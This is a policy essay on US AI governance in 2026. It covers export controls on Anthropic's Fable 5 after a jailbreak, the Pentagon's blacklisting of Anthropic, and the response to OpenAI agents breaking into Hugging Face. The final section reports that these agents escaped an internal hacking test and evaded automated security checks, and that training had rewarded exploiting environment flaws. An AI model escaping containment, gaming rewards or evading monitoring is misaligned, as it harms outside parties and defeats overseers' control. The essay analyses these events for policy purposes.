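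The first of the government's two main replies is that distillation lets a rival copy part of the technology through access alone. Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can sometimes recover something like the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow and difficult copying should make access to a chatbot an export when it doesn't do so for ordinary software.

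The other reply, in Rozenshtein's account, is that some answers could arguably be exports themselves. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled, so instructions for building one might qualify if a model gave them to a foreign user. This theory is stronger because the answer does cross the border. But almost all of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on every answer would be justified only if the safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

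In January 2026 the House tried to address the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still a proposal in November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

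A court could have settled these questions. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes the plaintiff, Legion, as a litigation-technology company that used Anthropic's models. Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may have little reason to decide whether they were lawful. If the government can end each order before a court rules on it, doubts about the orders' legality may do little to restrain officials.

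### The case for acting fast

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Anthropic's description of them partly supports this concern. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

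Rozenshtein summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides showed officials the jailbreak, and that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, which Anthropic refused to do. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. If he was right, a few days of public access could have done lasting damage, because an attacker who had used the model to find a flaw would still know about it after the model was switched off.

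Officials also had to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. A small gap in a safeguard can turn out to be the start of a much larger one, and waiting for a full investigation would have left the model available to everyone. This is the best argument for a fast emergency power, though it justifies a pause of a few days better than it justifies a control with no end date.

### The objections

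Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws it revealed were minor. It later tested less capable models on the same material. Several found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The eight included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 away from Chinese intelligence officers would not have denied them that ability.

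Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. The tests measured only what this jailbreak had revealed, so they could not rule out that someone would improve the method and reach the more dangerous abilities of Mythos 5. Kessler told the House in July that the government had made its own assessment, but the public has not seen it.

Anthropic objected more broadly, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that every developer's safeguards have some weakness. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could release almost nothing. This argument overstates the effect on releases if officials apply the rule only to models with unusual hacking ability. It still supports a published test of severity well, because a developer can't prove that nobody will ever find a jailbreak.

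More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Two days later it had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, the letter's organiser and a former Facebook security chief, said the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. A model that refuses to look for flaws can't help defenders find them. The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

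The specialists' support for Anthropic carries weight because many work for other companies and know how attackers operate. But they are also customers who would lose a useful tool, and most would not have seen any intelligence about foreign governments' plans.

The choice of target also raised the suspicion that the order was a punishment. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. These facts don't prove the suspicion, since Amazon's report concerned Fable 5 and not its rivals. A published standard applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

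### The government had reportedly cleared Fable 5

Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The only source for the claim that the government then approved the release is an unnamed person close to Anthropic, who spoke to Reuters. The government was not supposed to approve models under the voluntary testing order that Trump had signed a week earlier.

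If the claim is true, the government changed its mind within three days. A regulator can reasonably do that when it receives new evidence, but a company with a formal licence, such as a drug maker, knows what its approval means, who can suspend it and how to appeal. Anthropic had at most an informal assurance, which gave it no protection when Amazon's report arrived. Under an arrangement like this, a developer that submits a model for pre-release testing provides the government with information but gets no certainty in return.

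### What Anthropic promised in return

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered computing power for government research and early access to its reports on attackers. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also wrongly flags harmless programming requests more often,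 so the model became less useful to defenders, as Stamos had feared.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what weaker models already offer would score low on the first measure. If Commerce had adopted a scale like this before June, the two sides could have argued about how to score a jailbreak rather than about each other's motives.

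The 30 June letter allows Commerce to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments therefore work much like licence conditions, although Anthropic no longer formally needs a licence. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

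Lutnick's public explanations were equally vague. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the negotiations as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. In September he said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Another developer could not tell from either statement whether its own model was safe enough to sell.

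### Has Commerce used the power again?

Commerce does not appear to have sent another letter like this about an AI model, but such letters are private, so outsiders can't be certain. It may not need to send many, because a White House request is harder to refuse when a competitor has just lost its two best products. In late June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive said the process was not "optimal".

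In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended Commerce's control over remote access by restricting chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. This rule has a clearer legal basis than the Anthropic letter because it restricts physical chips that cross a border. Commerce also published the text and asked for comments, though it put the rule into effect without waiting for them.

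The same rule deleted a listed control on model weights that President Biden's administration had introduced in January 2025 and President Trump's never enforced, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The deleted control was more conventional than the one Commerce had placed on access to two models five months earlier under a disputed theory, because weights are the part of an AI model that fits export law best.

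### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried to control software exports before. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for decades most of its users were soldiers, spies and diplomats. The government therefore classed strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as missiles and tanks. Companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad.

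In the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to search. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in about eight days.

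Netscape had to check that people downloading the strong version were entitled to it, and the check was enough trouble that many Americans settled for the weak version. As with Fable 5, a rule about foreigners left Americans with a worse product because a company could not easily tell the two groups apart online.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another.

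In late 1996, President Bill Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. This put a civilian department in charge, but Bernstein still wasn't free to publish online because Commerce also required licences. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing them. Clinton's order said the government was controlling encryption software for what it could do, not for the information it contained. A government could make the same distinction to defend controls on AI.

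In May 1999 an appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one, finding that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and allowed no court review of refusals. Those criticisms would also apply to the letter of 12 June 2026. The ruling has limited authority, however, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before that hearing could take place. Companies could then sell most consumer encryption abroad after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

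### How far the precedent goes

The encryption controls did not permanently keep strong encryption from foreigners, because the mathematics was public, foreign companies could write their own programs, and anyone with a copy of a program could send it abroad in minutes. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors without the same limits. AI developers could face similar losses. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

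The old controls also made Americans less secure long after the government relaxed them. In 2015, fifteen years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

But the controls probably did help the officials who wanted them, by slowing the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products and giving the NSA several more years of readable messages. Much of the evidence is secret, which makes it hard to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks. Companies and Congress were also pressing the government to relax the controls, so the change can't be credited to Bernstein alone.

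The comparison with encryption software is weakest for a model like Fable 5. Once an encryption program was abroad, no official or company could recall it. Anthropic kept the model's weights on computers it controlled, so it could cut off all users worldwide in an evening. The encryption precedent is therefore poor evidence that governments can't control access to hosted models, though it is much better evidence about models with openly published weights.

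The free-speech argument is also harder to apply here. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. A challenge to an order like Lutnick's would need another basis, such as a customer's right to receive a model's answers. Legion made a related argument that the models' output is informational material of a kind that American sanctions law protects. The Bernstein ruling would be more useful to a researcher who had to get a licence before publishing model weights than to a company that sells access to a chatbot. Even in the researcher's case, a judge would first have to decide whether billions of numbers that no human can read express ideas as source code does.

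## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department when another part of the US government issued the export order in June 2026. In March the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. A court in California has ruled one version of the designation unlawful, but a court in Washington has upheld another.

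### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out the two disputed uses. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or enforce the policy by technical means.

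In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that the law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. Analysts could never read them all, but a model could use them to work out where each owner sleeps, worships and protests.

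On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth also warned Amodei that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, but he did not do so.

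Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. For example, the government can move its order for tank armour to the front of a steelmaker's full order book. The closest equivalent for Anthropic would be a requirement to serve the military first when computing power is scarce.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its terms, which is harder to justify under the Act. The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, though the government could have replied that Anthropic had already negotiated special terms for the military. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would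 have gone further, because the government would have been demanding a product that didn't exist.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. An official who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to force it to supply more of them, although governments can depend on suppliers they distrust, as when countries buy gas from hostile neighbours.

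### What the orders forbade

The government issued four overlapping orders, and they bound different people.

| Order | What it forbade | Whom it bound | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trump's post, 27 February** | All use of Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency | Ruled unlawful in California |
| **Hegseth's post, 27 February** | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Every company doing business with the military | Ruled unlawful in California |
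| **Designation under section 3252** | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | The Defense Department and its contractors on those systems | Ruled unlawful in California |
| **Designation under section 4713** | Anthropic's products in work for the Defense Department | The department and its contractors | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post was the most extreme. It would have forced Amazon, which supplies computing power to Anthropic and cloud services to the military, to choose between the two customers. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

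The surviving designation is narrower. An aircraft maker can't use Claude to write fighter jet software under a defence contract, but it can use Claude for work on its airliners. Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains. The ban can be hard to obey, though, because a contractor may not know that a tool it bought from another company runs on Claude.

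### Two laws written with sabotage in mind

Congress enacted what is now section 3252 of the military code in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's computers to attack. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. To use the law, the defense secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain why to Congress.

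Section 4713 of the public-contracts code, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power. However, it refers to "any person", rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under this law go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The difference in wording helps explain why it won only one.

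### The ruling in California

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for speaking publicly, denied it a chance to respond and misused section 3252. Lin blocked the first three orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

Lin's finding on free speech relied heavily on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had stayed silent, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the dispute were about speech. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had praised Anthropic and given it a high security clearance.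 On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access a model once it is on the military's systems. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before using. The government dropped the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

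This is poor evidence of the expertise people expect from a security body. The department's regulations require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation. If Hegseth had shown the memo to Anthropic before the designation, the company could have corrected the mistake within days.

Lin concluded that section 3252 covers covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. That reasoning would apply even if officials had been polite. Her finding of retaliation depended much more on how openly they had expressed their anger, so a retaliation claim might be harder to win against a future secretary who said less in public.

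### The ruling in Washington

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

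On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. It held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Here too the government had given up the claim that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

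The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Almost every software company arranges how its product works, so on this reading a firm that sold digital maps with a built-in block on using them to aim missiles could be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

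Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This slightly overstates the ruling's reach, because a secretary must still find that the designation is necessary for national security and that milder measures won't work. But the majority also excused the department's procedural failures, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed the decision, which implies that a supplier's right to respond is weakest when an official has already decided.

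The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation remains in force.

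### Should a supplier decide?

The department's best argument is that the armed forces should be controlled by a president, whom voters can remove for misusing them, rather than by Anthropic's chief executive, whom voters can't remove. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander couldn't wait for the company's answer if drones were minutes away from an American ship.

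Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it, but objects to a supplier keeping control over the military's lawful uses of a product it depends on.

This is a good reason to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Lin confirmed that it could choose any supplier. But the department needs a further argument to justify stopping other companies from using Claude. It argues that ending its own contracts would not remove Claude from subcontractors' products. That is a real problem, since a missile maker's supplier could build Claude into a component without the department choosing it. However, Michael's memo didn't mention subcontractors, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts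 with excluded firms.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. No American statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the department's directive on human judgement in the use of force, which the department can rewrite. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is therefore partly agreeing to whatever the department later decides to allow. Arms makers have always accepted this, but AI, unlike a rifle, can be used to sort through the records of every citizen.

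### The deals with other companies

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had ever raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

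If the layer is a filter that blocks some requests, it gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had, because a filter can stop a soldier in the middle of a task and a contract term can't. The Washington majority worried about a supplier designing a model to refuse work the department considers authorised, and this worry would apply at least as well to a filter. The department may have accepted the filter because it agreed with what the filter blocks. If so, OpenAI's protection from a designation depends on staying on good terms with the department.

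The government also kept using Anthropic's models after blacklisting the company. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed, and the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". In November, he said the department did not use Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

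He said this the day after Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. In court, the company had estimated that the full set of orders could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Its growth since then doesn't disprove that estimate, because Lin suspended the broadest orders within a month. A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might not have survived that month.

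### Would separating buying from oversight help?

A defence ministry that oversees frontier AI is also a customer for it, so it often wants models to refuse fewer requests, even though its oversight role may require developers to make them refuse more. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Michael has both roles himself, since he negotiated with Anthropic for the department and is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force.

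The conflict would become more serious if Congress made NSA testing compulsory, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A developer negotiating a military contract while the NSA reviewed its next model might give up a restriction on surveillance in the hope of a faster review, even if the testers were impartial. Moving the reviews to a civilian regulator would remove most of that pressure.

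Civilian regulation would not have prevented the blacklisting, because Hegseth used the Pentagon's purchasing powers. Civilian agencies might not resist the president either. The Treasury and the health department began ending their use of Claude within days of Trump's post, and the day after it, even the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise a Claude model.

A civilian regulator might also have no authority over the uses in dispute. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws mostly don't cover military use. If a new federal law didn't either, the department and its suppliers would still have to negotiate over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

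Congress could settle more of these questions by legislating when agencies may use AI to search bulk data about Americans and how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. Officials and companies would both have to follow those rules. Congress could also limit section 4713 to hostile conduct and require a hearing before an agency designates an American company, except in a real emergency. The department could still stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked.

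## One incident, many authorities: the response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

No single authority was responsible for handling an accident like the Hugging Face breach, whereas the Pentagon was clearly the government party in its dispute with Anthropic. Attorneys general, the FTC, Congress, the White House and the European Commission all responded, mostly using powers that legislators had created for other purposes.

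| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or did | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | OpenAI | Noticed that models in testing could reach the open internet | Internal monitoring |
| **27 June** | OpenAI | Received another alert and let the test continue | Internal monitoring |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach and told law enforcement | Its own decision |
| **21 July** | OpenAI | Said that its agents were responsible | Its own decision |
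| **July** | White House | Monitored the case | No formal power reported |
| **23 July** | Two members of the House | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Legislation, still in committee in late November |
| **3 August** | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to keep its records and stop the tests | A letter citing consumer-protection and privacy laws |
| **By 26 August** | Alabama's attorney general | Demanded information from OpenAI | Subpoena |
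| **26 August** | METR and Redwood Research | Published an outside analysis | OpenAI's invitation |
| **September** | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then demanded information | Subpoena |
| **29 September** | White House and six companies | Signed the White House Accord | None, because it is voluntary |
| **30 September** | FTC | Confirmed an industry-wide investigation | Consumer-protection law |
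| **4 October** | White House | Created the Super Intelligence Force | Existing executive powers |
| **6 November** | European Commission | Sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act; no formal proceedings announced by early December |

### OpenAI had warnings from late May

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. After a second alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

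OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings when the proper tools failed. A regulator that examined only finished models, or only the security of the test environment, could easily have missed this.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company still didn't know who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Hugging Face had ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model.

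OpenAI then asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done in both companies' networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI (2026)). METR and Redwood published 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings of late May and 27 June fell outside those dates, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and why they let the test continue.

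### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Lieu presented it as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*. However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The breach probably affected the bill's timing more than its contents, which may be why the text fits the breach poorly.

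The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that operates a system and offers it to others if the system meets a $100 million computing threshold and the company's revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year meets a $500 million threshold. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

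Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

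If the Homeland Security Secretary determined that one of these had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. These rights are still clearer than those Anthropic had when it received its export-control letter.

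A company could face penalties of up to $2 million for each day a report is late, so a 30-day delay could cost it $60 million. Defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day.

### Why the bill might not cover this breach

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is adversarial testing). OpenAI said publicly that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation in which it prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). On a plain reading, the breach is therefore excluded.

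Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. This is a fair argument, but the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, weakens it because OpenAI could say that a test remains structured even after its controls fail.

The exclusion is sensible because developers should try to provoke bad behaviour before customers do, and they might test less if they had to report every alarming result. But that reason doesn't apply when a test damages a company that never agreed to take part. Congress could keep the exclusion for what happens inside a test and remove it for any effect on outside computers.

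The bill may also fail to reach systems that a company doesn't offer to anyone else. Broadband Breakfast reads it this way and notes that one of the models in the breach was unreleased. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says this internal research model carried out most of the breach. But the definition of a covered *system* mentions only the cost of computing, while the condition about offering it to others appears in the definition of a covered *company*. A court might therefore decide that ChatGPT makes OpenAI a covered company and that the Act then applies to its expensive unreleased models too.

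The revenue test raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December. If "such technology" means that particular model, the model earned nothing in 2026, so the Act wouldn't cover it until January 2028, by which time the developer may have replaced it several times. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the Act would cover a leading developer from the start.

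Homeland Security could fix some of this, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. Roll Call reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill text on Lieu's website doesn't give it that power. Only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

### Would a kill switch have helped?

Even a bill with no gaps might have done little in July. The Next Web reports that much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, and Hugging Face ended it before OpenAI had connected it to the test. So during the attack, Homeland Security would not have known which company to send an order to. Once OpenAI had made the connection, it also announced its agents' role sooner than the 15-day limit would have required.

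The reporting rule would have mattered more before the breach. If the Act had been in force and had covered testing, the escape that OpenAI noticed in late May might have counted as a loss of control. A report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, during the weekend of the attack and too late to help. Officials would also have needed someone who could recognise that an escape was serious even without a victim, which OpenAI's own staff apparently failed to do.

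Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to deal with intrusions like this one. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a government standard could also create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the minimum. The timeline supports his doubt about speed. His argument about the baseline is weaker, because OpenAI missed its own warnings when no federal law set a minimum. Supporters of the bill point out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its most powerful systems.

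A kill switch for rogue agents may also be harder to build than to mandate. California's governor recently called for research into one, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If agents have copied files or installed programs on other people's computers, switching off the original model may not undo all the damage.

The bill's sponsors also want people to learn from failures, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill* lists preserving forensic records among the bill's aims. But the Act would require a company to preserve a model's weights and activity records only once an emergency order is issued. If the danger had passed and Homeland Security saw no reason for an order, the company would have no duty under the Act to keep that evidence.

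Lieu told reporters in November that Congress could pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

### The states asked first

State attorneys general were the first authorities known to have made legal demands of OpenAI. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) dates their letter to 3 August. It came from 15 Republicans, although the Republican president opposes state regulation of AI. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI keep all relevant records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the tests were safe.

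A court could later punish a company for destroying records after receiving a warning letter, but the letter can't force the company to stop testing. Alabama went further by issuing a subpoena, which a court can enforce.

California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta believes developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. General laws can be an advantage here because a consumer-protection statute written long before frontier AI has no exemption for AI testing, whereas newer laws such as the EU's AI Act contain exemptions to protect research.

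OpenAI said it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information. A subpoena is still useful because it doesn't depend on the company's willingness and because the state chooses the questions. Bonta can ask about May and June, which OpenAI left out of the work it gave METR and Redwood.

California's frontier AI law was less useful. Officials need a company's report to learn the facts that determine whether the company had to file one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are less certain, because a model that deceives its developer can trigger the duty to report even if nobody is hurt. When they wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide. A month later, METR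 and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. That finding strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report, though a lawyer would still have to show that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Criminal law and the FTC

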